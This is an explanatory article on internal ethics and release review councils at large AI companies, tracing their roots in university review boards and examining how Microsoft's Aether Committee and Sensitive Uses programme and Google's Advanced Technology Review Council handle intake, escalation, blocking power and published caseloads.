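# Internal ethics and release review councils at large AI companies

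## What an internal review council is

An internal review council is a standing group of a company's own staff that judges projects or releases on ethical or safety grounds. Its members come from several parts of the business, such as legal, privacy, research and policy. Most large AI companies have at least one such group, and they use the names committee, board, council and advisory group more or less interchangeably. The members read a file about each case and then either give advice or make a decision. The usefulness of the review depends on details that companies seldom publicize, such as who can send cases to the group and who can ignore its conclusions.

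A body's name is a poor guide to whether it is an internal review council. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers both groups of employees and panels of outsiders. Its examples include Microsoft's Aether Committee, an internal review council that advises the company's leadership, and Meta's Oversight Board. The Oversight Board is a separate legal entity, so it is not an internal council, although its rulings on Facebook and Instagram posts bind Meta.

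An outside advisory panel consists of people who do not work for the company. Google announced an eight-member panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and shut it down a week later, after employees petitioned against two of the appointments. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the outside board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned because the company had announced taser-carrying drones for schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues point out that employees on an internal council can more easily learn what is happening at the company. However, they have less protection if they oppose a popular project, and senior management can disband the council at any time. Some companies have both an outside panel and an internal council. *SCOR* (2025), a paper on AI governance in business, gives the software maker SAP as an example.

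A board committee sits above management. Directors set the company's strategic priorities and can replace its senior executives, though many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. A review council handles individual cases at a lower level of the company and usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

An internal review council judges the evidence that model-testing teams produce. For example, a red team, which attacks a model to find out how it fails, might report that the model gave dangerous chemistry advice in three of a hundred attempts. The council would then judge whether three is too many.

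Legal compliance is the easiest of these to mistake for ethical review, partly because lawyers often sit on the council. A compliance department checks whether a product is legal. Most of what reaches a council is already lawful, and Sandler and Basl observe in *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019) that organisations have very little guidance on ethical responsibility beyond the law.

### Where the idea came from

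Companies modeled these councils on review boards at universities and hospitals. For forty years the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute studied untreated syphilis in Black men, deceived them about the risks and withheld the cure once doctors had one. After this and other abuses, American policy makers decided that federally funded researchers had to meet moral standards. They left enforcement to a local board at each institution rather than to a central office, according to the American Association of University Professors' *IRB Final Report*. A 1974 act required an institutional review board (IRB) to approve human-subject research funded by the federal health department, and the "Common Rule" of 1991 extended this requirement to such research across the federal government, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of research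 ethics committees.

Privately funded research stayed outside the rule, so a company could experiment on its users without asking any board. Under the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board weighing a study's risks also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Those effects are much of what people worry about with AI.

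An experiment at Facebook illustrates the first gap. For one week in January 2012, researchers altered the news feeds of a small fraction of users to see whether moods spread from person to person, Fox News reported. A scientific journal published the results in June 2014. Critics attacked the lack of IRB review and informed consent, and the journal published an "Editorial Expression of Concern", according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. Facebook said users had consented by accepting its Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, according to the privacy group EPIC.

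That October the company's chief technology officer conceded in *Research at Facebook* that the study would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people" (Schroepfer, 2014). He announced a panel of senior researchers and of staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy, along with extra review for work on particular groups of people, on deeply personal matters such as emotions, or with academic partners. No outside body reviewed the panel, and Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) objected that nobody could judge it without knowing its members and its process. At about this time Microsoft's research arm built its own system, which Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, described as customised to the needs of web researchers.

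These early schemes dealt with research on people. The AI principles that companies published between about 2016 and 2019 extended the concern to the effects of a technology once it was in use. Google, for instance, responded to staff protests over a US Defense Department contract by stating that it would not pursue AI weapons. Someone still has to decide how such principles apply to a particular contract. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) argues that writing the principles is in many ways the easiest step, and that the harder work is deciding what privacy or justice requires in a given context and building an organisation able to act on it. A review council is one attempt at this harder work.

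### One product, step by step

Suppose a software company has built a tool that analyzes phone calls and estimates how distressed the caller is. A bank wants to buy it for the line customers call when they fall behind on their loans. The product, the bank and the mishaps below are invented. The steps are common, though few companies have all of them in writing.

The case starts when the product manager fills in an intake form that describes the tool, the customer and the data. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how every employee at the company had to propose a study to a trained research lead before starting it. Reviewers at this stage have little beyond the applicant's own account, so a manager who writes "call quality analytics" where "emotion detection" would be more accurate partly determines the outcome. If the manager files nothing, the tool isn't reviewed at all.

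A project goes to review when it meets a written condition, called the trigger. University committees often use a checklist that sends research involving children or deception to the full committee and lets one or two members approve the rest. At Facebook, research leads could quickly approve a test of a button's colour, while a study of how people cope with a breakup went to an extended group of five experts. The bank's tool should meet any sensible trigger, since people in debt are vulnerable and a distressed voice is personal, but a badly written trigger could miss it. If the condition is "uses identifiable personal data", the team can strip the names from the recordings and skip the review, even though researchers have shown that others can often re-identify such data. Facebook addressed this problem by letting the research lead send *any* proposal to the extended group.

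The reviewers then gather facts, such as how accurate the tool is with regional accents and what the bank will do with the score. Most of the answers come from the team that wants to launch, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information from reviewers, overemphasise some details or hide others in long documents. They advise checking several sources against one another, including a few trusted employees. The people in debt are unlikely to be represented. None of the corporate committees the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to had a lay member or an outside expert on its board, although one claimed to have consulted more than 25 experts about a single biomedical project.

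Much of a council's deliberation depends on procedure. Under the Common Rule, a majority of the IRB's members must be present, including at least one from outside the sciences, and a member with a conflicting interest may supply information but take no other part. A company council need not follow any of these rules, so the executive whose bonus depends on the bank's contract may have a vote. The default also matters. At Facebook, research in extended review began only when the full group agreed, so a deadlock stopped the project. Where a launch goes ahead unless the council objects, the product is released even if the council deadlocks or never meets.

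The decision is usually yes, no, or yes with changes. An IRB that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Without such a record, it can be hard to establish later who decided, or whether anyone did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that AI developers publish. One of those policies left the deployment decision to "the appropriate governance function", and that company scored 10% on whether a committee advises management about risk.

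The council might approve the tool on the condition that the bank uses the score only to pass distressed callers to experienced staff and deletes the audio after thirty days. Breaches of such conditions tend to go unnoticed. For example, a contractor might leave the storage setting at one year, with nobody at the software company responsible for checking it. The product also changes after approval. Researchers under an IRB must report planned changes and wait for approval, except when a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to the subjects. That rule would be a heavy burden on software with weekly updates, so a council has to specify which changes require another review.

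The head of sales thinks the conditions will lose the contract, and appeals. Escalation means passing a hard or disputed case to a more senior body, and it works best if the company has named that body in advance and holds the launch until it decides. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, lists the options for handling their concerns: no formal procedure, referral to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body, or, in grave cases, the government. Its warning that a single employee is a limited safeguard applies to councils too, because that employee may well report to the chief executive who wants the sale.

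Six months after launch, the bank might start using the scores to decide who gets a payment holiday. Traditional ethics committees are poorly placed to notice such a change, because many of them do nothing further once they have approved a project. The Common Rule, however, requires at least yearly review of many riskier studies and lets the review board suspend or end its approval. One corporate committee told the Ada Lovelace Institute that it goes back to projects at several stages, including after publication. The institute could not tell whether other companies do the same.

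### Advisory and blocking power

The outcome in the bank's case depends on whether the council has advisory or blocking power. An advisory council makes a recommendation and somebody else decides, while a council with blocking power can stop a project or release unless a named higher authority reverses its refusal. Companies differ in which power they give their councils. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops described some boards that make non-binding recommendations and others that can halt a project or send it back to an earlier stage.

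University boards have a stronger power than either. University officials may reject research that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. The eCFR's *§ 225.112 Review by Institution* still contains this rule in a 2026 copy of the federal code. So a dean who wants a study to go ahead can't ask anyone else inside the university to overrule the board.

Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, because the board is part of the company it would bind. Its blocking power comes from an internal rule, which the people who wrote it can change. They expect boards with binding decisions to be more effective, but they also expect many companies to resist creating them. They add that a board with substantial powers would itself need oversight. Other teams may also assess risks less thoroughly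 themselves if they come to rely on the council. A council that only advises can still influence decisions, especially if executives who reject its advice must do so in writing. Members can also threaten to resign, and other staff can protest.

This is why it matters who appoints, pays and can overrule the members. A chief executive who fills each vacancy can change the council's direction over a few years without changing its rules. Control over pay gives a company similar influence. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance, so that a ruling is less likely to affect the next budget. Members of an internal council lack this protection because their salaries and promotions come from the company whose plans they judge. The problem also arises outside AI. Coons quotes a former head of a commercial IRB who recalled doubts about whether for-profit ethical review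 could work, given that sponsors and scientists paid for it and research participants did not. The Common Rule slightly offsets such pressures by requiring IRBs to include one member with no other tie to the institution.

The power to overrule the council is harder to assess from outside. A company could truthfully say that its council can "block" launches whether appeals go to the directors or to the vice-president who runs the product, though the two arrangements differ a good deal.

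### Review of a use and review of a release

The council in the example had to decide whether the bank could use the tool for this purpose. A release review decides whether the underlying model may be released at all, and to whom. The same speech model could easily pass a release review, because most customers will use it to caption meetings, and still be the wrong tool to use on people in debt.

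Use reviews and release reviews need different evidence. For a use, the council needs information about the customer, the people affected and what happens when the tool makes a mistake. It relies on test results for a release, since nobody can list all the future users. A use review usually starts from the setting, such as lending, policing or health care, while a release review may start from a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that calls for review or extra safeguards. Mistakes about a use are easier to undo, because a company can end a contract with a bank but cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded copies.

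How a company releases a model affects how much it can review the model's use later. If customers reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can check who they are and cut them off. Schuett and colleagues discuss this as "structured access". They also discuss staged release, in which a developer releases a smaller model first and larger ones only if no serious misuse turns up.

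A release gate, the step a model must pass before it reaches users, can also come too late, because staff may work with a powerful model for months before the public sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) therefore proposes a separate board to approve use inside the company and decide which employees get access and for what purpose. At Microsoft, the Aether Committee advises the leadership on AI in general and has considered uses that could do serious harm, among other subjects. The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft describes as joint with OpenAI, reviews models before release.

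## How Microsoft's Aether Committee came to pick out sensitive uses

Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research arm, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether Committee in 2016, and Horvitz has chaired it. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Its members came from across Microsoft and specialised in AI, ethics, law or policy. They recommended policies and practices to the company's leadership. Much of the public record of Aether's early years comes from *Aether Committee*, an account on Horvitz's website, so it largely reflects his view.

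Aether worked through a main committee and a set of working groups with specialist co-chairs. Microsoft's 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI* lists groups on bias, explaining an AI system's recommendations, reliability and safety, how people interact with AI, and engineering practice. These groups gave advice and built tools such as FairLearn, which helps developers look for bias in their models. The group on sensitive uses instead judged particular products and customer deals.

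### The three criteria

The Sensitive Uses group first needed a way to decide which projects to look at. In 2017 it proposed a trigger with three criteria. In the version on Horvitz's site, a proposed product or service is a sensitive use if there is a significant probability that its use or misuse will do at least one of these things:

1. Cause a person significant physical or psychological injury.
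2. Have a consequential negative effect on a person's legal position or life opportunities. Legal position includes whether the law treats someone as a minor, an adult, a parent, a guardian or a person with a disability. It also includes marital, immigration and citizenship status, and legal rights, for example in criminal justice. Life opportunities include access to jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and welfare, and the terms on which people get them.
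3. Restrict, infringe or undermine a person's ability to realise their human rights. The list covers dignity and equality, freedom from discrimination, life, liberty and security, equal protection under the law and in criminal justice, and privacy. It also covers freedom of movement, of thought and conscience, of opinion and expression, and of peaceful assembly and association.

These criteria describe what could happen to people and name no particular technology, which is probably why the definition has been "remarkably stable", in the words of Horvitz's site, while the products changed from face recognition to chatbots. The criteria also cover "misuse", so a sales team can't avoid review by pointing out that the contract forbids a dangerous use if customers are likely to do it anyway.

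The threshold has changed more than the categories. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says employees must report a project if its reasonably foreseeable use or misuse *could* have one of these effects, which is a lower bar than "significant probability". For example, a wrongful arrest that happens once in ten thousand searches is easy to foresee, but a sales manager could argue that it isn't significantly probable.

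*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training unit for other organisations, shortens the categories to denial of consequential services, risk of harm, and infringement of human rights. A model that sets insurance premiums might not lead to anyone being refused cover, but it would change the terms on which people buy it, so the full second criterion would apply and "denial" might not. Since ordinary employees decide what to report, the wording they remember matters more than that of the policy.

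### How a hard case moved up

The Sensitive Uses reviewers studied each case in detail, compared it with earlier cases and wrote guidance for the product team. Following precedent saves time and helps similar customers get similar answers, though reviewers can also repeat a poor early decision in later cases.

While Aether ran the programme, the Sensitive Uses group sent novel or difficult cases to the main committee, which discussed and refined the group's conclusions. Aether took any remaining questions to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives. According to *Aether Committee*, the executives received summaries of the case and of the group's and committee's discussions, often with several options and an assessment of the tradeoffs.

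For a face-recognition contract, for example, the options might have been to decline, to sell for one purpose only, or to run a trial first. A list of options is more useful to an executive than a yes or no, and it makes clear who is responsible for the choice. It also makes the council easier to disregard, because an executive who picks the most profitable option on the list hasn't overruled anyone.

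### A face-recognition request from intake to decision

Microsoft uses a face-recognition request as the worked example in its training unit. An unnamed law enforcement agency wanted a system to supplement its existing identity checks. It proposed using the system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee entered all three uses in Microsoft's central intake tool.

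The tool sends each report to a local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who links a business team with the central reviewers. According to another Microsoft training unit, leaders of engineering and field teams nominate the Champs, who do this on top of a full-time job. Their role is to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". Champs know the products and customers well, which helps them ask sensible questions. But the first person to examine a deal may be a close colleague of the people who want to sign it.

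In the example, the Champ worked with the account teams, the customer and the company's Office of Responsible AI to assess the risks. The next step is to search past cases. If an earlier decision covers a similar situation, its guidance can be reused without a new deliberation. If none does, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents the case to Aether's Sensitive Uses working group.

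All three uses went to the working group. Microsoft says this was because they touched on one or more of the sensitive-use categories. The explanation is puzzling because every case has to do that to enter the process, and it leaves open whether the Champ had found any precedent.

The working group decided each use separately and declined to support the traffic stops. It thought neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. Microsoft notes that face recognition is more likely to misidentify women and minorities, and that identifying people in uncontrolled settings can lead to improper arrests. The company explained its concerns and the customer dropped the idea. The group called the use "premature", which suggests it could decide differently if accuracy improves.

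Microsoft did agree to support a small proof-of-concept trial for the two uses inside prisons. It wanted appropriate human control over the system and a two-way feedback channel. The customer had to train the staff who would use the system and come back to Microsoft before deploying it in any other way. There is a reasonable case for treating prisons differently, since a prison knows who its inmates are and can control the cameras and lighting. But prisoners are in a poor position to object, and Microsoft doesn't discuss this in its account.

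The purpose of the agency's request changes during the example. At intake, the agency wanted to check drivers' identities, which could mean comparing one face with one licence photograph. By the time of the decision, the purpose was to identify "persons of interest", which suggests a search against a watchlist and is considerably riskier. The Champ may have discovered the broader purpose while gathering facts, or Microsoft may have described the request loosely. If the Champ did discover it, a reviewer who relied on the intake form would have judged the wrong product.

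This teaching example gives no date or customer name, so outsiders can't check it, but it is unusually specific for a company's account of its own refusals.

### The Office of Responsible AI takes over

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, a central department, and handed the Sensitive Uses programme to it. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the Office. The Office writes the company's internal AI rules, helps employees and customers follow them, reviews sensitive cases, and works on public policy. Aether kept its advisory role and turned to questions the rules didn't yet cover.

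The Office also wrote Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, with help from Aether's experts. The Standard turns the company's six AI principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability) into requirements for product teams. For example, teams must complete an impact assessment that identifies possible harms and ways to reduce them. Microsoft produced the first version in 2019, released a revised one publicly in 2022, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023.

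The Standard sets a baseline for all AI products, and a Sensitive Uses review often adds requirements for a particular one. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, distinguishes sensitive uses from "unsupported" uses. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that a system's developers didn't design or evaluate it for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. A team has to notify the Office about a sensitive use, but it considers unsupported uses in its own impact assessment.

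Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard with contributions from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The new version separates the rules for AI that Microsoft develops from the rules for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements always apply, and others apply only in certain scenarios, such as when an AI system acts on a user's behalf or holds emotional conversations. Microsoft says in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it reserves some of its strictest measures for systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. This structure lets the Office change the rules for one type of system without revising the rest.

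The transfer from Aether to the Office seems to have been more gradual than the 2019 date suggests. Microsoft's 2020 statement still lists sensitive uses among Aether's working groups. In the face-recognition example, the case passes through a Champ, but Aether's working group makes the decision, and the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) dates the Champs programme to 2020. By the time of the 2024 report, the hardest cases went to a Sensitive Uses Panel, which draws on employees with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The route through Aether described in the training unit is therefore probably out of date.

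### Laser studies

According to Horvitz, Aether's best-known work since then is a series of investigations called Laser studies. In each one, experts from several teams spend weeks or months examining what a new and possibly disruptive AI technology can do and how it might go wrong. They then recommend immediate safeguards and longer-term research, and share the results with senior leadership.

Microsoft commissioned Laser studies of pre-release versions of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4. According to *Aether Committee*, the product teams received guidance months before the systems became generally available. A team can still change a product's design at that stage, but a review in the last week before launch can do little more than add a warning or delay the date.

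Laser studies are advisory, and Horvitz describes no rule that makes a launch wait for their recommendations. He calls the Copilot and GPT-4 studies influential but gives no example of a team removing or postponing a feature because of one. Their influence is hard to judge without at least a list of the recommendations and what the product teams did about them.

Aether has also run research projects outside product review. A 2019 project developed ways to certify where a photograph or video came from. It led to Project Origin, a collaboration with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*, and later to an industry coalition working on the same problem.

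### Who can decline or limit a deal

Aether cannot decline a deal, because it only advises. According to Microsoft's training material, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters. These executives are also responsible for the company's commercial results, so they have an interest in making the sale.

Most cases presumably never get that far. The Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI gives each project specific mitigation requirements. The team can fairly clearly impose conditions, since Microsoft describes "requirements" that it issued and a product group then met. It is less clear whether the team can refuse a project. In the face-recognition example, the working group "determined" that Microsoft wouldn't support the technology's use in traffic stops, but elsewhere in the same training unit Microsoft says it has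 "advised" teams not to proceed.

These Microsoft documents don't say what would happen if the Office opposed a large contract that the head of the sales division insisted on. The contract might stop until the executives ruled, which would give the Office blocking power. Or the Office might have to persuade the executives to intervene, in which case it would have only advisory power, though with good access to top executives.

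Microsoft keeps a list of restricted uses, and its current Standard bars deployments in these categories. The company added new categories to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act bans, and its code of conduct for business customers now prohibits using its AI services for social scoring. A fixed prohibition is cruder than case-by-case review, but it doesn't depend on an employee persuading a vice-president.

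Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council, which is above the Office. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. The council meets quarterly to oversee the programme's progress, which would be too infrequent to decide most customer deals. The company's responsible AI leaders also report to a board committee.

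### What the caseload shows

Microsoft has published three transparency reports with figures for the Sensitive Uses programme. The periods they cover don't quite join up.

| Period | Cases | Share involving generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 | nearly 70% |
| 2024 | no total published | 77% |
| January to June 2025 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | no share published |

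Microsoft's cumulative count of submissions since 2019 was over 900 in its 2024 report and over 1,900 in its 2026 report. If the earlier total runs to the end of 2023, the programme received roughly 550 cases in the following eighteen months, or about 30 a month. The rate was 25 a month in 2023 and at least 37 a month in the year to June 2026. The workload has therefore grown steadily, but much more slowly than the use of AI in Microsoft's products.

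The share of cases involving generative AI may have risen simply because generative systems make up more of what Microsoft builds, so the rise doesn't show that they are more dangerous than older systems. The 2026 report gives other measures instead. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences and a tenth in financial services.

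The same reports give much larger numbers for a separate process, Microsoft's pre-release review of generative AI products in general. Employees submitted more than 1,300 cases to that process in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. A product can go through both reviews, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

### What reviews have changed

A published case involving synthetic voices gives a better sense of what the reviewers ask for. In 2024 Microsoft wanted to use OpenAI's GPT-4o model to let people talk with its Copilot assistant. During the Sensitive Uses review, internal and external red teams tested the underlying model and the finished product, with and without extra safeguards. One risk was that the system might imitate a real person's voice. According to Microsoft, the product team added a mechanism that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices on offer.

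Microsoft also restricts who can use custom neural voice, a service that generates speech in a customer's chosen voice. It approves customers individually and forbids them to impersonate political figures in a way that could mislead the public. Government agencies must meet strict criteria before they can use Microsoft's face-recognition services. Microsoft presents these as general controls on customers and doesn't attribute them to particular Sensitive Uses reviews. In 2020, however, it said Aether had given input on its decisions about face recognition.

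Another case is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that a draft might include something the radiologist hadn't found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in the patient's record without the radiologist's sign-off. By the end of the public preview, radiologists had accepted half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. Microsoft offers this as a sign of quality, and it may well be one, but a busy radiologist who trusts the software too much would also accept drafts unchanged. The acceptance rate therefore can't show whether the sign-off works as a safeguard.

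More recently, reviewers have examined agents such as Copilot Cowork, which they reviewed because it can act for an office worker by sending emails and arranging meetings. The team made it ask for explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. It also refuses requests to assess an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

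These products all reached users, with safeguards that seem sensible but that engineers might have added anyway. Microsoft rarely describes what a product looked like before the review, so readers can't easily distinguish the reviewers' contribution from ordinary good design. Microsoft also selected the cases itself.

### What the figures leave out

The most obvious omission from the Sensitive Uses sections of the three transparency reports is a count of refusals. *Aether Committee* confirms that reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific applications. The three reports don't say how often Microsoft made any of these decisions. What it has published would fit either one refusal in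 1,900 submissions or two hundred, which would suggest very different programmes.

A low refusal rate could mean that the reviewers approve everything, or that sales teams have learned not to propose deals they expect to lose. Microsoft would also have to decide what counts as a refusal. The police agency in the training example withdrew its traffic-stop request after hearing the company's objections, so the company could record the case as a refusal, a withdrawal or an approval with changes. A breakdown of outcomes, with a few anonymous examples of each, would be more informative than a single percentage.

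Microsoft's use of the word "case" is somewhat ambiguous. The team behind Copilot for Security, a tool for cybersecurity analysts, submitted its product as a possible sensitive use, and the reviewers then confirmed that it was one. Some submissions presumably fail this check, yet in 2026 Microsoft described the same 450 or so cases both as submissions and as reviews. It also starts its count in 2019, two years after the programme began, and doesn't report how many cases reached the Senior Leadership Team or how often the executives disagreed with the reviewers.

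Microsoft relies on employees to recognise and report sensitive uses, so a count of submissions leaves out any project that nobody reported. The company says 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of a conduct course that features responsible AI prominently, but this is weak evidence that a salesperson will report a deal that might fall through as a result. In the past year Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, giving employees another way to report a project that a colleague has kept out of review.

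## How Google's executive council decides cases under the AI Principles

At both Microsoft and Google, the hardest cases go to senior executives. Google created a standing council, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), to decide them under the company's AI Principles. Google published those principles in June 2018, after staff protests over its Defense Department contract, Project Maven. The original *AI Principles* listed seven objectives, such as benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue.

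That December, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president of global affairs, announced a formal review structure with three levels in a post, VentureBeat reported. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, ran the process day to day and made the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied specialist knowledge. A council of senior executives took the most difficult issues, including decisions that affected several products. 9to5Google reported that the company had already conducted more than 100 reviews.

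According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the senior experts had the authority to make launch decisions, so they could settle a case themselves. Two years later, the company described the levels of review rather differently in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*.

| Level | December 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Responsible innovation team | Product teams, with their own privacy, user-experience and safety experts |
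| Second | Senior experts from across Alphabet | Responsible innovation team, plus review committees for areas such as Cloud and Health |
| Third | Council of senior executives | ATRC |

By then the central team shared the middle level with committees that specialized in particular business areas. For example, the Health Ethics Committee, which Google created in 2020, includes specialists in bioethics and clinical medicine. It takes the hardest questions from the Health Ethics Cafe, an informal forum where any employee can raise a problem at any stage of a project. Google later set up a separate review process for consumer hardware, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

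### Who sits on the council

Google's 2021 account is the best evidence that the unnamed council of 2018 is the ATRC. In it, Google gives that name to the executive committee at the top level and credits the same committee with a 2018 decision on face recognition. (The ATRC isn't the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, the short-lived outside panel of 2019.)

Google describes the ATRC as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reported that it had more than a dozen members, all top executives and engineers. Neither account names a member, and 9to5Google reported in 2018 that Google had not publicly named the leaders or members of any of its three groups.

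A council of senior executives can enforce its decisions because few people in the company can ignore them. But, like Microsoft's top executives, its members may also have an interest in the sale. Google doesn't explain in its description of the ATRC who picks the members, whether they step aside when their own product comes up, or what happens if they can't agree. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that he thought it unrealistic to expect company ethics committees to become transparent and independent, and that he preferred external oversight.

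### How a review runs

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment.

Any team can ask for advice, and Google encourages employees at every level to apply for a review. Reviewers also look at a steady flow of research papers, product ideas and other projects, and identify which of the principles apply. This process is looser than Microsoft's, which requires employees to report any project that meets one of the three sensitive-use criteria. Google's summary contains no such requirement, so a team that never applies may avoid an ethics review unless somebody else notices the project. However, a separate Privacy Advisory Council reviews all projects for privacy concerns.

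During the analysis, reviewers estimate how large and widespread the benefits and harms could be. They apply precedents and consult Google's specialists in fields such as security and fairness. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) adds a framework that defines risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers first consider the risk without safeguards to help them decide which projects need the most attention. They also count the harm of not launching. This is plainly fair for a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease, because patients lose something if it never arrives. But it also gives every product team an argument for going ahead, and the team is usually the best source of claims about its product's usefulness.

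Reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the application. In 2022, Google described the possible results as approval, approval with recommendations, or a broader rework. It reported that most reviews ended in approval for launch if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions, but gave no percentage. Google wrote in its one-page summary that reviewers "decide", but in its 2022 update that they "provide launch guidance", which sounds closer to advisory power.

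The last step, adjustment, covers technical tests, changes that reduce the risk and, where necessary, advice from outsiders such as human rights experts. Although this step comes after the decision, many decisions are probably approvals conditional on these adjustments.

Reviewers can approve one part of a project and withhold another, as they did in an early case involving synthetic speech. Google researchers had written a paper on a system that could adapt to a new voice with much less data than usual. It could help people who had lost their voices, but a fraudster could also use this kind of technology to impersonate someone. The reviewers judged the paper's risk to be limited because the method needed better recordings than someone could collect from the internet, and listeners could still tell the copy from the real speaker. Google therefore approved the paper but decided not to release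 the models or the code for building such voices from arbitrary data.

Google loosened its conditions on Parti and Imagen, two systems that generate images from written descriptions. At first, even Google's own testers could not generate people, because reviewers were worried about deepfakes and pornographic images. The testers were disappointed, especially as other companies' models allowed it. Competition helped to reopen the decision, but Google did not change the rule until researchers had produced 20,000 synthetic faces and shown that an existing classifier worked well at detecting faces in generated images. It then allowed people in the images as long as no face looked photorealistic. Google still kept Imagen from the public in 2022, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes about jobs.

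### When a case rises to the executives

According to the one-page summary, the council of senior executives (the ATRC) makes any decision that might affect multiple products. In 2021 Google described the council's role more broadly, saying that it handled escalated cases and the most complex and precedent-setting ones, and made policies for more than one product area.

These conditions depend on a case's reach and difficulty, not on how much harm it could do. A dangerous product that only one division sells could therefore stay with that division's reviewers, unless they found the case complex or chose to send it up. Reviewers would probably send up an obviously dangerous product, but the rule leaves that to their judgement, whereas a written severity threshold would require it.

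Questions about emotion recognition cross product lines, because a phone, a video service and a cloud product could all analyze a user's face. In 2020 the ATRC held back new emotion recognition services. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the responsible innovation team, told Reuters that one reason was that different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The following year, the decision led a Google Cloud committee to review a 2015 product that sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

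In 2021 the council considered large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It decided that research could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. This made review mandatory for these models, whereas the ordinary intake process has no mandatory trigger. According to Google, its conversational model LaMDA had gone through eleven separate reviews by the end of 2022. The rule presumably also covered Bard, the chatbot Google launched in 2023.

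### The face-recognition decision

Google's best-known precedent concerns a general-purpose face-recognition API, an interface that would let customers' software use Google's. Customers could supply photographs of anyone and search for the same faces elsewhere. A shop might use it to look for known thieves, or a government to look for people who had attended a protest.

In 2018, Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed that the company not offer such an API until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. The ATRC agreed and advised Cloud to focus on narrower products. That December, 9to5Google reported that Google had also paused a small number of other product uses.

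The narrower product took several years. After consulting people inside and outside the company, Cloud developed Celebrity Recognition, which Google calls "highly constrained", and asked the ATRC to approve it. The council did, and Cloud released it. The 2018 decision thus postponed a broad product and guided the design of a narrower one.

The proposal to hold back the product came from Cloud, the division that would have earned money from it. Google did give up a product that customers might have bought, and it presents the case as a tough decision that put ethics ahead of a business opportunity. But the executives were supporting a cautious division, which is much easier than stopping one that is determined to sell. The emotion ruling might be a better test of the council's power, though Reuters doesn't report whether any product team opposed it.

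### How Google's precedents differ from a court's

In its one-page summary, Google compares its use of precedent to case law, and the comparison is partly apt. Celebrity Recognition could go ahead because it differed in a relevant way from the product the executives had stopped, just as lawyers distinguish new cases from old ones. The executives' decisions also guide the levels below them.

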